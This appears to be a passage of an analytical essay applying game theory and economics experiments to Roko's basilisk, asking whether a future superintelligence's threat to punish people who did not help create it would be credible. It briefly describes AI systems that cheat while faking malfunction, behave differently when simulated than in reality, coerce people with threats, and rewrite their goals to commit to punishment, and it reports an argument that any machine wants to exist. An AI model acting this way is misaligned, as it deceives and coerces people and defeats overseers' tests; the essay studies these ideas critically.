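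In one of their examples, only one player reads the other, as a human would have to read a future machine. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. In the equilibrium, the second player submits a program that always returns the $4. The first player's program runs that program twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns the $4 both times.

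Running the program once would not be enough. Suppose the second player changed it to keep everything a quarter of the time. It would pass a single check 75% of the time and earn $2.25 on average, more than the honest program's $2. With two checks, it would pass both only 56% of the time and earn about $1.69.

The same applies to a machine that punishes only some refusals. The target would learn little about how often it punishes from observing it once. The target would also have to be sure that the machine behaved the same way in the simulation as in reality. A machine that could tell the difference might punish whenever someone was simulating it and bluff otherwise.

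### What people lack

Each of these methods requires access that people do not have to a superintelligence that nobody has built.

| Method | What the reader needs | What a person has now |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing code | The exact text of the other program, and agreement on it beforehand | No text |
| Proof | The code, in a form that allows proofs about what the program will do | General arguments about possible machines |
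| Simulation | A working copy, enough computing power to run it, and often control over its random numbers | Nothing to run |

Humans have trouble reading each other in this way too. Oesterheld tells Filan that he may have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but people have no source code he can run. He contrasts this with a charity that publishes the code of the AI system it uses to distribute donations, so other people or their programs can inspect it. He adds that the results about program games would not apply to an AI system whose owners disclosed nothing about how it worked.

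Partial access may not be enough either. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a belief about their opponent, given as probabilities for the programs it might be. Even a detailed belief can be useless. A player has what they call "undetectable deviations" if it could always swap its program for one that acted differently but looked the same to the opponent. The opponent's response then cannot depend on what the player does.

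Suppose, based on the costs used earlier, that Alice complies whenever she thinks there is at least a 10% chance that Bob's threat is real. If she can't tell a Bob who would punish her from one who is bluffing, her estimate will be the same for both. So Bob has no reason to punish, whether she correctly puts the chance at 2% or wrongly puts it at 40%.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can deviate without being detected, the stable outcomes are those of the original game. For threats, this still allows the equilibrium in which the target complies and the threatener plans to punish any refusal. But in that equilibrium the threatener would do just as well by bluffing, and bluffing would be better if even one target refused.

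Testing an early version of the machine would leave a similar gap. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an observer sees only a program's responses to certain test inputs, the program's maker can change its responses to any other input undetected. To learn from tests whether a superintelligence would punish a refusal, people would need to present it with a refusal it couldn't distinguish from a real one.

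A player that can find no proof either way acts on its default. DupocBot defects unless it proves that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets $15 and CupodBot gets nothing.

The April 2026 post puts the burden of proof on those who say the machine won't punish anyone. A person who follows this rule complies unless they can prove that the threat is a bluff, much as CupodBot does. Someone else might refuse unless they can prove that the threat is real. Neither can inspect the machine to get that proof, so the first complies and the second refuses, whatever the machine's policy is.

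Some existing programs can get the access that humans lack. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write their strategies as Python programs and exchange the code before play begins. Some of these programs could analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. If agents like these threatened each other, premise 4 would no longer be safe to assume.

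## Threats and commitments that are hard to check

A target might be unable to read the threatener's program but still have some information about it. It might receive a report that is usually right, or be able to spend resources to check whether the threatener is committed. Schelling argued that a commitment helps its maker only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. Economists have since worked out what happens when the other side may be misinformed or must spend resources to find out, and they have tested some of their results on students.

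### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether moving first is still an advantage if the other player might misperceive the move. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with the payoffs below. The players could be two producers deciding how much to make, with the leader deciding first.

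| | Follower makes little | Follower makes the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader makes a lot** | Leader 5, follower 2 | Leader 3, follower 1 |
| **Leader makes the normal amount** | Leader 6, follower 3 | Leader 4, follower 4 |

If the leader and the follower decide at the same time, he does better with the normal amount whatever she does. Her best reply is also the normal amount, so each gets 4. If she sees his decision before making her own, he should make a lot. She then prefers to make little, because that gets her 2 instead of 1, and he gets 5. He gains by committing to an amount that would be a mistake if her decision were already fixed, much as a threatener gains by binding itself to punish.

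Now suppose that the follower sees only a report of what the leader did, and that 1% of reports are wrong. If she is certain that he made a lot, she will treat a report of the normal amount as an error and make little anyway. But then he could make the normal amount and get 6, so she was wrong to be certain. The only stable pair of definite choices is the normal amount for both, just as if she had seen nothing. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise removes the first mover's advantage.

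The same reasoning applies to threats. A target who were certain that a threat was real would dismiss any report that it was a bluff, so the threatener would not need to make the threat real.

Bagwell's conclusion holds for pure strategies, in which each player picks one action for certain. Players can also use mixed strategies, in which they choose at random with fixed odds. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the original outcome when the noise is small. With 99% accurate reports, the leader makes a lot 99% of the time and the normal amount 1% of the time. The follower always makes little after a report that he made a lot, and does so 49% of the time after a report that he made the normal amount. She has a reason to take a report of the normal amount seriously because he makes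 that amount as often as reports are wrong, so the report is as likely to be true as false. He gets 4.99 on average, almost the full 5.

In another mixed equilibrium, the leader produces a lot only 1% of the time and gets 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players settle on an equilibrium selects the one that preserves the leader's advantage. However, *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that Oechssler and Schlag found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to the normal amount. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether a commitment works when the other player observes it slightly imperfectly.

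When Turocy varied the accuracy of the reports, the equilibrium that favours the leader survived as long as the reports were right at least 75% of the time. The leader gives up 1 by making a lot and gains 2 if this changes the follower's decision, so making a lot has to change her decision at least half the time. With 75% accuracy, the chance that she gets a report that he made a lot is 75% if he did and 25% if he didn't, a difference of exactly half. If the leader gave up less by committing, the commitment could survive less accurate reports.

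Similar results hold for larger groups, with some exceptions. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that slight noise in how a commitment is observed can destroy some of the outcomes it makes possible, but that for almost all payoffs at least one approximately survives. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* describes a class of games where this result fails and the value of a commitment depends on prices that other people set.

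### Paying for a look

Suppose instead that the follower can find out exactly what the leader did, but only by paying a fee. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) reports that in many standard games, even a small fee leaves both sides with the payoffs they would have if the follower could not see the leader's move.

*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) uses contests such as lobbying to explain why a leader loses the advantage of committing first when observing his effort is costly to the follower. If she can work out how much effort he will make, she learns nothing by looking, so she doesn't look. He foresees this and chooses his effort as if she could not see it. Making his effort unpredictable would give her a reason to look, but in these contests he always has a single best level of effort, so he would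 not stick to a random choice. Várdy (2004) had shown that in games with only a few possible actions, a mixed equilibrium can preserve the advantage if the cost of looking is small enough.

The result also changes if luck affects what the follower sees. In a long-jump competition, the second jumper sees how far the first one jumped, not how hard he tried. Even if she could predict his effort perfectly, she would still want to know the distance. Morgan and Várdy show that the first mover then keeps the whole advantage, as long as looking is easy enough.

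Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude more generally that when the follower is free to ignore the evidence or not to buy it, the leader gains by committing himself only if the follower has something to learn. Bagwell assumes, as do Morgan and Várdy, that the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do. In practice, people are almost always a little unsure of each other's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they have a reason to look at the evidence. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that the leader's advantage can return, even in pure strategies, if the leader knows something about his own situation that the follower doesn't.

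People are very uncertain about what a future superintelligence would do, unlike Bagwell's follower, who is so certain that she ignores the evidence. An accurate report of what the machine would do could well affect their choices, so Bagwell's result is a poor reason to dismiss the basilisk.

### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

A threatener that faced many targets in turn might hope to build a reputation. Selten's chain-store paradox concerns a monopolist who faces a new potential rival in each of a series of markets. If the rival enters, the monopolist either shares the market or fights a price war that harms them both. In the last market there is nobody left to deter, so the monopolist shares. Fighting in the second-to-last market therefore would not deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies back to the first market. Every rival enters, although it seems obvious that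 a few early price wars would scare off the rest.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson resolved the paradox by assuming a small chance that the monopolist was predisposed to fight. An ordinary monopolist then gains by fighting early, because rivals may mistake it for the aggressive kind and stay out until the last few markets. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts suggested that the predisposition might come from a commitment, such as contracts that reward managers for fighting.

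Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational monopolist would make this commitment if rivals might misread it. In their model, the monopolist has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a complete plan for all the markets. Rivals see a slightly unreliable report of the plan and an accurate record of what happened in earlier markets. Adolph and Wolfstetter proved that in the only equilibrium outcome, rivals enter every market and the monopolist never fights.

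To see why, suppose the committed monopolist planned some fights, and consider the last one. In equilibrium, rivals already know the plan, so they disregard the report of it. An uncommitted monopolist would copy the plan in all the earlier markets, so rivals learn nothing from its conduct there. When the last fight is due, the rival still thinks the monopolist is probably uncommitted and would give in, so he enters. The committed monopolist must then fight at a loss with no later rival to deter, so it would have done better to leave this fight out of its plan. The argument rules out any plan that includes fighting.

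Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow the monopolist to commit to a random plan. They acknowledge that allowing this might restore the value of commitment, as it does in Bagwell's game, but they think the usual ways of choosing between equilibria favour the outcome without fighting. Still, their result weakens the idea that a threatener could make its threats credible just by applying one policy to many targets. A future machine would be in a weaker position than the monopolist, because the monopolist's rivals can at least see how it treated the others.

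### What people did in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's claim at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their 142 participants included 120 economics students, who knew about equilibria and backward reasoning. The payoffs resembled those in the table above. If the leader committed and the follower gave way, he received 4.80 German marks and she received 2.40. If he committed and she did not give way, they received 1.60 and 0.80. If he did not commit and she chose her best reply, they received 3.20 and 4.80.

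To add noise, the experimenters had each leader write his decision on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the experimenters wrote the true decision or its opposite on the outside. The follower read the outside and made her own decision before opening the envelope. Players kept the same role throughout but never met the same opponent twice.

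| Accuracy of the report | Leaders who committed, first round | Leaders who committed, last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

If players had followed Bagwell's pure equilibrium, no leader would have committed in the noisy games, and followers would have ignored the reports. In the first round with 90% accuracy, most leaders held back. With practice they began to commit, because followers nearly always acted as though the report were true. Only 16 of the 212 decisions that followers made after a report of commitment went against it. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players come close to the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens. The evidence for the followers' half of that equilibrium is weaker,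 because few followers received a report that the leader had not committed.

Play also departed from theory in the games without noise. Leaders passed up the advantage in about a quarter of their decisions, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom. In 8 of 77 cases, the follower saw that the leader had committed himself and refused to give way, although this cost her 1.60 marks and she would never meet him again. Huck and Müller describe two followers as punishing leaders who had taken the larger share. Some people evidently carry out punishments that gain them nothing, at least when doing so costs them little.

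Other experiments had similar results. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Morgan and Várdy found in 2004 that leaders kept their advantage when followers paid a small fee to see the leader's decision, and lost it when the fee was large. In theory, any fee should have removed the advantage if players used pure strategies. In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) ran experiments in which followers saw either the leader's exact decision or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see the decision, as theory predicts, but did not exploit their position fully. Informed followers produced slightly more than would have been best for them.

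Morgan and Vardy offer a possible explanation for the gap between theory and behaviour. They show that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. This is because a player who expects the other to make mistakes has a reason to check what the other did.

Commitments can therefore work on real people even when the evidence of them is imperfect. But the reports in this experiment were right at least 90% of the time, and the experimenters made sure that each one depended on what the leader had done. The participants also improved by playing several rounds and learning the result of each. People who worry about a future superintelligence have had no such reports or practice. The followers' readiness to believe what was on the envelope suggests that people might also believe an unfounded report.

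### Paying to simulate an AI

Someone who has an AI's program can pay to run a copy and predict how the AI will act. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player has this option. Unlike in games between programs that read each other's code, only one player can examine the other, and that player has to decide whether running the copy is worth the money.

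In their main example, a client with savings of $100,000 considers letting a company's AI manage them. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the client and the company share equally. The company could instead have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. For $7,000, the client can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sealed-off computer and see what it would do. The AI cannot tell that this is a test, or cannot act on the knowledge. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are these:

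| | Honest AI | Cheating AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Client trusts it unchecked** | Client 25, company 25 | Client −100, company 150 |
| **Client checks first** | Client 18, company 25 | Client −7, company 0 |
| **Client walks away** | 0 each | 0 each |

The client can't check every time in equilibrium. If she did, the company would always be honest, and she could then save the $7,000. But if she never checked, the company would cheat. The stable outcome is a mixture:

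- The company cheats 7% of the time. An unchecked client then loses 7% of $100,000 on average through cheating, exactly the price of a check, so she is equally willing to check or to trust.
- The client checks five times out of six. A cheating company then gets $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, which is what it would earn by being honest.

On average the client gains $16,250 and the company $25,000. In another equilibrium, the company usually cheats, the client leaves without paying for a check, and both get nothing.

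If the price of a check fell to $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time, but the client would still check five times out of six. That is because her rate of checking has to keep the company indifferent between honesty and cheating, and the company's payoffs don't depend on what she pays the programmer. If a check cost more than $20,000, she would lose money on average, so she would walk away.

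Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes possible a better outcome for both sides whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games, it can harm the player who does the simulating, or harm both if they can cooperate only when the simulated player has some privacy. One of their examples looks very much like a threat:

| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
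|---|---|---|
| **Reader goes up** | Reader 0, other 3 | Reader 1, other 2 |
| **Reader goes down** | Reader 2, other 1 | Reader 0, other 0 |

If the reader can't look, the other player goes left, which is better for him whatever she does. She goes down, which gives her 2 and him 1. If she always looks before choosing, he can go right. Her best reply is to go up, which gives her 1 and him 2. He goes right only because she will see it and respond by going up, so she would prefer to be unable to look.

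### When the AI's random choices stay hidden

These results assume that a simulation shows exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that randomises in a way the other side cannot predict, so a simulation reveals only the probability of each action.

Suppose an investor can lend a robot's owner $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000, and if it defects, it takes the investor's money. Before lending, she can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot cooperates. If it always cooperated, the owner would be tempted to lower the rate to 99%, because an investor who had checked would still lend. He could keep lowering it to about 83%, where she would break even on the loan. But she would then never recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to check. Without checks,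 the owner would rather have the robot defect, so in the only equilibrium she doesn't lend.

Checking becomes useful again if the investor has a more cautious option. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, so that each side gains $10,000 if it cooperates and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. The owner must now keep the rate of cooperation at about 88% or higher, since below this she would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88%, full trust earns her almost $6,000 on average, enough to pay for the check. There is then an equilibrium in which both sides profit.

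Kovařík and colleagues also prove that learning only the odds cannot help the two sides reach a better outcome if the simulated agent sees the other's choice before it acts. A threatener does see that choice, because it learns whether the target has refused before it decides whether to punish. But the target of a threat is not looking for a mutually better outcome, and the proof does not establish what the target gains or loses by checking.

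### A threat that the target can check

This example uses invented numbers to apply the method of simulation games to a threat. As before, the threatener gains B = 100 if the target complies and loses E = 1 by punishing, while the target loses D = 100 by complying and H = 1,000 if punished. The threatener can now either make its threat real by paying K = 10 for a device that will punish any refusal, or save the money and bluff. The target can pay V = 7 to learn whether the device exists. If it does pay, it will comply with a real threat and refuse a bluff.

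| | Real threat | Bluff |
|---|---|---|
| **Target complies unchecked** | Threatener 90, target −100 | Threatener 100, target −100 |
| **Target refuses unchecked** | Threatener −11, target −1,000 | Threatener 0, target 0 |
| **Target checks first** | Threatener 90, target −107 | Threatener 0, target −7 |

In one equilibrium, the threatener always bluffs and the target refuses every threat without checking, so neither side gains or loses anything. The threatener would only lose money by buying the device, because the target would refuse anyway. The target has no reason to pay for a check when every threat is a bluff.

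In another equilibrium, the target refuses only after checking. The threatener bluffs V/D = 7% of the time, so a check saves the target 7 on average, which equals the cost of checking. The target checks K/B = 10% of the time, so being caught loses a bluffer 10 on average, which equals the price of the device. The threatener gains 90, and the target loses 100 on average whether it checks or not.

In a third equilibrium, between these two, fewer than 1% of threats are real. The target refuses without checking about 89% of the time and checks otherwise. It loses about 7.8 on average, and the threatener gains nothing.

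Lowering V makes checking easier, but it does not help a target in the equilibrium where it complies or checks. At V = 1, only 1% of threats would be bluffs, but the target would still lose 100 on average. It would also check just as often as before, like the client in the trust game. Random punishment makes less difference here than it did with the robot, which gained whenever it defected. A threatener that punished only some refusals would save at most E, and it would save nothing in this equilibrium because the target never refuses a real threat.

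Making checks expensive does help. Checking is better than complying only if the chance of a bluff is above V/100, and better than refusing only if the chance of a real threat is above V/900. The two conditions can't both hold if V exceeds 90, and once V exceeds D = 100, a check costs more than complying. The target then never checks, so the threatener has no reason to buy the device. In the only remaining equilibrium, the threatener bluffs and the target refuses.

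For a threat from a future superintelligence, V is in effect infinite, because no amount of spending would reveal how a machine that does not yet exist would behave. The machine might be able to make its threat real for much less than 10. If K were 0.001, only one target in 100,000 would need to check, but somebody would still have to be able to.

A target can therefore be worse off if it is able to verify threats. If everyone knows that it can't check, it loses nothing by refusing. If it can check at a cost of 7, it may lose 100, and it would be better off paying almost that much to make checking impossible. This assumes that the target gives in once it finds that a threat is real. Kovařík and colleagues make the same assumption in their games, where a player who simulates the other always makes the best reply to what it sees, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results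 apply.

The harm comes from the threatener's belief that the other side is probably informed, not from the information itself. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer show this with a game in which the leader doesn't know whether the follower will see his move. If the chance is below two-thirds, he acts as though she won't see it, and each side gets 6. If it is above three-quarters, he commits himself, and the follower gets 2 whether she sees his move or not. Between these probabilities he randomises, and a follower who sees his move gets 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for one who doesn't. Within any one equilibrium, therefore, a follower never does worse by seeing the move.

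People do not naturally avoid information to protect themselves. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) ran a bargaining experiment in which a player could commit to not seeing what the other side would demand. This was the right move in theory, but participants took a long time to learn to make it.

Reading about the basilisk does not give a future machine this kind of advantage, because a person cannot check a threat just by reading about it.

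## What bluffs are worth once targets expect them

Even if a superintelligence would only bluff, people might still obey it. A shopkeeper faces a similar choice when a stranger demands protection money. Some strangers belong to a gang that burns down shops, and others only pretend to. A pretender's chance of being paid depends on how common real members are and how much a fire would cost the shopkeeper.

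### Real punishers and bluffers

Economists study such problems with signalling games, in which one player knows something about itself and the other has to guess it from what the first player does. Suppose that a share r of threateners always make the threat and always carry it out if the target refuses. The rest never punish, but each can choose whether to bluff. The target cannot tell a real threat from a bluff.

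The target loses D by complying and H if punished, so it complies only if the chance that the threat is real is at least m = D/H. With D = 100 and H = 2,000, m is 5%.

If r is at least m, every bluff works, because even when everyone who can bluff does, a share r of all threats are real, and that is enough to make the target comply.

When r is below m, targets would refuse if everyone bluffed. The outcome then depends on F, the amount a bluffer loses when a bluff fails. For example, a fake gangster might be arrested, or the real gang might beat him up.

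Suppose a bluffer has nothing to lose, so F is zero. If targets complied even occasionally, everyone would bluff, because they could gain something by it. Only a share r of threats would then be real, and targets would stop complying. So targets never comply, and the real punishers get nothing either.

If a failed bluff does cost something, the two sides settle on a mixture. Let β be the rate at which the others bluff. The chance that a threat is real is then r/(r + (1 − r)β). The target is undecided when this equals m, which gives

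β = r(1 − m)/(m(1 − r)).

The target's rate of compliance, c, has to leave the bluffers undecided too. A bluff gains B with probability c and loses F with probability 1 − c, and these balance when

c = F/(B + F).

With r = 1%, m = 5%, B = 100 and F = 10, threateners who wouldn't punish bluff about 19% of the time, and targets comply with about 9% of threats. Out of 10,000 possible threateners, 100 would punish and 1,900 of the other 9,900 bluff, so exactly 5% of the 2,000 threats are real. The table compares the three cases, assuming a real punisher loses E = 1 each time it punishes.

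| | Threats made | Targets who comply | Bluffer's average gain | Real punisher's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m = 0.5% (H = 20,000)** | 100 real, 9,900 bluffs | All | 100 | 100 |
| **m = 5%, bluffing free** | 100 real, at least 1,900 bluffs | None | 0 | −1 |
| **m = 5%, failed bluff costs 10** | 100 real, 1,900 bluffs | 9% | 0 | 8.2 |

If F, the penalty for a failed bluff, rose from 10 to 100, the others would end up bluffing just as often, but targets would comply half the time. The higher penalty would deter some bluffers at first. More of the remaining threats would then be real, so targets would give in more often, which would draw the bluffers back. The real punishers would benefit most, since their average gain would rise to 49.5.

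### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when people should believe such messages. In one example, a company is deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job or an easy one, and only she knows how able she is. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she will tell the truth and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even if she lacks it, so the company learns nothing from the claim.

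Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they said. The threat "I will punish you if you refuse" is neither. A bluffer wants to be believed as much as a real punisher does, and being believed gives the bluffer no reason to punish anyone. A target who believes the threat complies, and punishing one who refuses would still be a waste.

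Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, which the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one in which the sender behaves the same way whatever its type and the receiver ignores the message. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling when the sender has no reason to lie. But according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes (2024), nothing better is possible when the sender always wants the same response. This applies to a threatener, who always wants the target to comply.

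Targets may still comply with an uninformative threat. If r is at least m, they comply because real punishers are common enough, and they would have been just as afraid before the threat.

This is closer to the basilisk, because a future machine sends no message. A bluffing machine would lose nothing when people refused, because it had made no claim that could prove false. F is therefore zero, and the case in which 9% of targets comply does not arise.

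### Bluffing in poker

The same formulas appear in the theory of poker, which Émile Borel and John von Neumann helped to found. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, analyses a simple game in which two players each put *a* dollars into the pot. The first player then draws a card that wins with probability *P*, and only that player sees it. The first player can bet *b* dollars or check, which ends the game without a bet. If the first player bets, the second can fold and give up the pot, or match the bet to see the card.

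Folding corresponds to complying with a threat. The pot, 2a, corresponds to B, and the bet, b, corresponds to F, because a bluffer loses the bet when the opponent calls. Ferguson and Ferguson find that the opponent should fold with probability b/(2a + b), which equals F/(B + F). If the chance of a winning card is at least (2a + b)/(2a + 2b), the first player should always bet and the opponent should always fold. This threshold corresponds to m, and substituting it into the formula for β gives Ferguson and Ferguson's bluffing rate.

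*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives an example in which a player has a 25% chance of a winning hand and can bet the size of the pot. The player should bluff with one losing hand in six, and the opponent should call half the time. Out of 24 hands, the player would bet on the six winners and three of the 18 losers, so two-thirds of the bets would be honest.

In this game, more than half of the bets must always be honest, because the opponent risks only b dollars and could win both the pot and the bet. With a pot-sized bet, a player can bluff only once for every two winning hands they bet. Threats can work even when far fewer of them are real. If the punishment is 20 times as bad as complying, a target may give in when only one threat in 20 is real, so there can be 19 bluffers for each real punisher.

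How often the opponent folds doesn't depend on P unless P is high enough to make the opponent always fold. Similarly, if r doubled from 1% to 2%, the others would bluff about 39% of the time instead of 19%, and targets would still comply with 9% of threats.

Ferguson and Ferguson assume that both players know P, but they write that in a real game it would be remarkable if both players arrived at the same value, even though both know what is in the deck. Nobody has a population of superintelligences to count, so r can only be a guess.

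### Bluffs depend on real punishers

As r falls towards zero, the number of bluffs that targets will tolerate also falls towards zero. If people knew that every superintelligence would bluff, no superintelligence would gain anything by bluffing.

Organised crime provides some evidence of how bluffers depend on real punishers. In Smith and Varese's model (*The role of information and reputation in the Mafia*), business owners pay because they fear the Mafia, and this attracts fakers who demand money in its name. The owners then refuse some demands to weed out the fakers. Some of these demands come from real Mafiosi, who punish the owners to restore the Mafia's reputation, and the fakers return. Smith and Varese conclude that places with mafias are inherently turbulent.

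*The Extortion Relationship* (2016) simulates this idea on a computer. Each owner faces a demand for 100 and possible damage of 1,000,000, so m is one in 10,000. An owner who has just been punished puts the probability of being punished for refusing again at 1, then divides it by 1.1 after every step without punishment. The owner therefore pays for 96 steps and refuses at the 97th. When each punishment cost the Mafia as much as ten owners paid, it could not afford to keep punishing, and everyone refused to pay, even in simulations without fakers.

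Bluffers can also profit when targets mistake them for people who carry out their threats. In 2016 a gang that had revived the name Armada Collective emailed businesses and threatened to knock their websites offline unless they paid in bitcoin. More than 100 customers of the internet company Cloudflare received the threats, but Prince reports in *Empty DDoS Threats* that the company could not find a single attack by the gang. The gang still collected hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to iTnews' *DDoS blackmailers scare users with empty threats*. Other criminals do carry out such attacks, so the businesses had some reason to be afraid. Farrell and Rabin note that people question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should.

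There is no such record for superintelligences, because no machine from the future has ever punished anyone. A machine would also have no reason to choose to be a real punisher in this game, because targets can't tell a real threat from a bluff. The real punishers must therefore be what *Signaling Games* calls behavioural types, players who are bound to one strategy whether or not it benefits them.

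*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how a machine might commit itself to carrying out threats by rewriting its goals so that it strongly disliked failing to do so. Like any commitment, this would help the machine only if others could at least partly observe the change, and people who lived before the machine could not observe it. For the basilisk, r therefore consists mostly of machines that would punish people for other reasons, such as a desire for revenge.

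### Pascal's mugging

Even a tiny share of real punishers can exceed m, because m can be tiny too. If D is 100 and H is 100 million, m is one in a million. Someone who simply multiplies the harm by its probability would then comply even if they were 99.99% sure that every superintelligence would bluff, because the remaining 0.01% is a hundred times m. Unless r is exactly zero, a large enough H will always push m below r, and people often imagine the basilisk's punishment as enormous or endless.

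This problem is much older than the basilisk. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, since they might gain an infinite reward while giving up only something finite. Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* replaced the infinite reward with a finite but vast threat. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes.

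Yudkowsky worried about AIs that judge a claim's probability by how simple it is to describe. A number like 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the threatened harm can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that multiplied the two would hand over the money. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise he made. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over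 the wallet.

### Responses to the mugging

Before he gives in, Bostrom's Pascal makes a good objection. He thinks there is perhaps a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would repay 20,000. Likewise, if the chance that a threat is real falls faster than the punishment grows, a bigger threat is less persuasive. We might expect this because a bluffer can threaten punishments he has no ability to inflict. The economist Robin Hanson similarly suggested assigning a lower probability to claims that one person can affect a huge number of others. Yudkowsky later objected that someone who applied this rule strictly would have to reject such claims even when the evidence was overwhelming.

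The objection is weaker against a superintelligence than against a man in an alley, since the machine might really have vast resources. But the imagined punishment is chosen by whoever tells the story, not by the machine, and the storyteller can multiply H by a million without making anything in the future more dangerous.

Another response is to hold that there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, in which case m cannot fall below D divided by that limit. This is enough to deal with Yudkowsky's mugger, but it might not help someone frightened of the basilisk. If they put the chance of real punishment at one in 1,000, the limit would justify refusing only if it were less than 1,000 times as bad as complying.

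People could also ignore very small probabilities. The LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled cut-off, but says that the choice remains somewhat arbitrary. This response, too, depends on the person's estimate. People who discuss the basilisk give figures as far apart as one in 100 and one in 10 billion, and few people would consider one in 100 small enough to ignore.

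Some critics object to the consequences of giving in. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that if people took such threats seriously, anyone could control them by making up a big enough number. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might rewrite its goals to become immune to these threats, which is one way to adopt a policy of refusing.

Other commenters asked why paying the mugger should make the deaths less likely. He might kill the people because he was paid, or typing a random string of letters might cause their deaths. One reply was that the mugger had said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance. This reply doesn't work for the basilisk, because no machine has given its word, so its defenders need another reason to think that complying is safer than refusing.

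### Rival threateners

The traditional reply to Pascal's wager is that for every god who rewards believers, someone can imagine another who rewards only atheists, so the wager gives no reason to believe in any god. Future machines could also make opposite demands, like the two AIs in the LessWrong discussion that would each punish the other's helpers. Another machine might wish it had never existed, or punish anyone who gave in to threats.

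Let r₊ be the chance that refusing leads to a punishment that complying would have avoided, and r₋ the chance that complying leads to one that refusing would have avoided. If the punishments are equally bad, complying is better only when

(r₊ − r₋)H > D.

Suppose that r₊ is 1 in 1,000 and r₋ is 0.9 in 1,000. The difference is 1 in 10,000, so with D = 100, complying is better only if H exceeds 1 million. Without the rival, the threshold would be 100,000. The two demands mostly cancel, but this only multiplies the required punishment by ten. Yudkowsky made the same point about the mugging, that a large enough harm makes even a tiny difference between the probabilities decisive.

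People who take the basilisk seriously argue that the demands do not cancel. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prefer existing, since otherwise it could not pursue that goal. A machine that wants never to have existed seems much less likely. So helping to create a superintelligence is more likely to serve the goals of the one that eventually exists than to work against them.

This is a reasonable argument against the claim that every imaginable machine has an equally likely opposite. But it shows only that each machine would want to exist, so rival machines would have conflicting demands. Making one machine more likely to be the first superintelligence makes its competitors less likely to be first. If wanting to exist gives a machine a motive to punish people who didn't help it, it gives the machine an equally good motive to punish people who helped a competitor.

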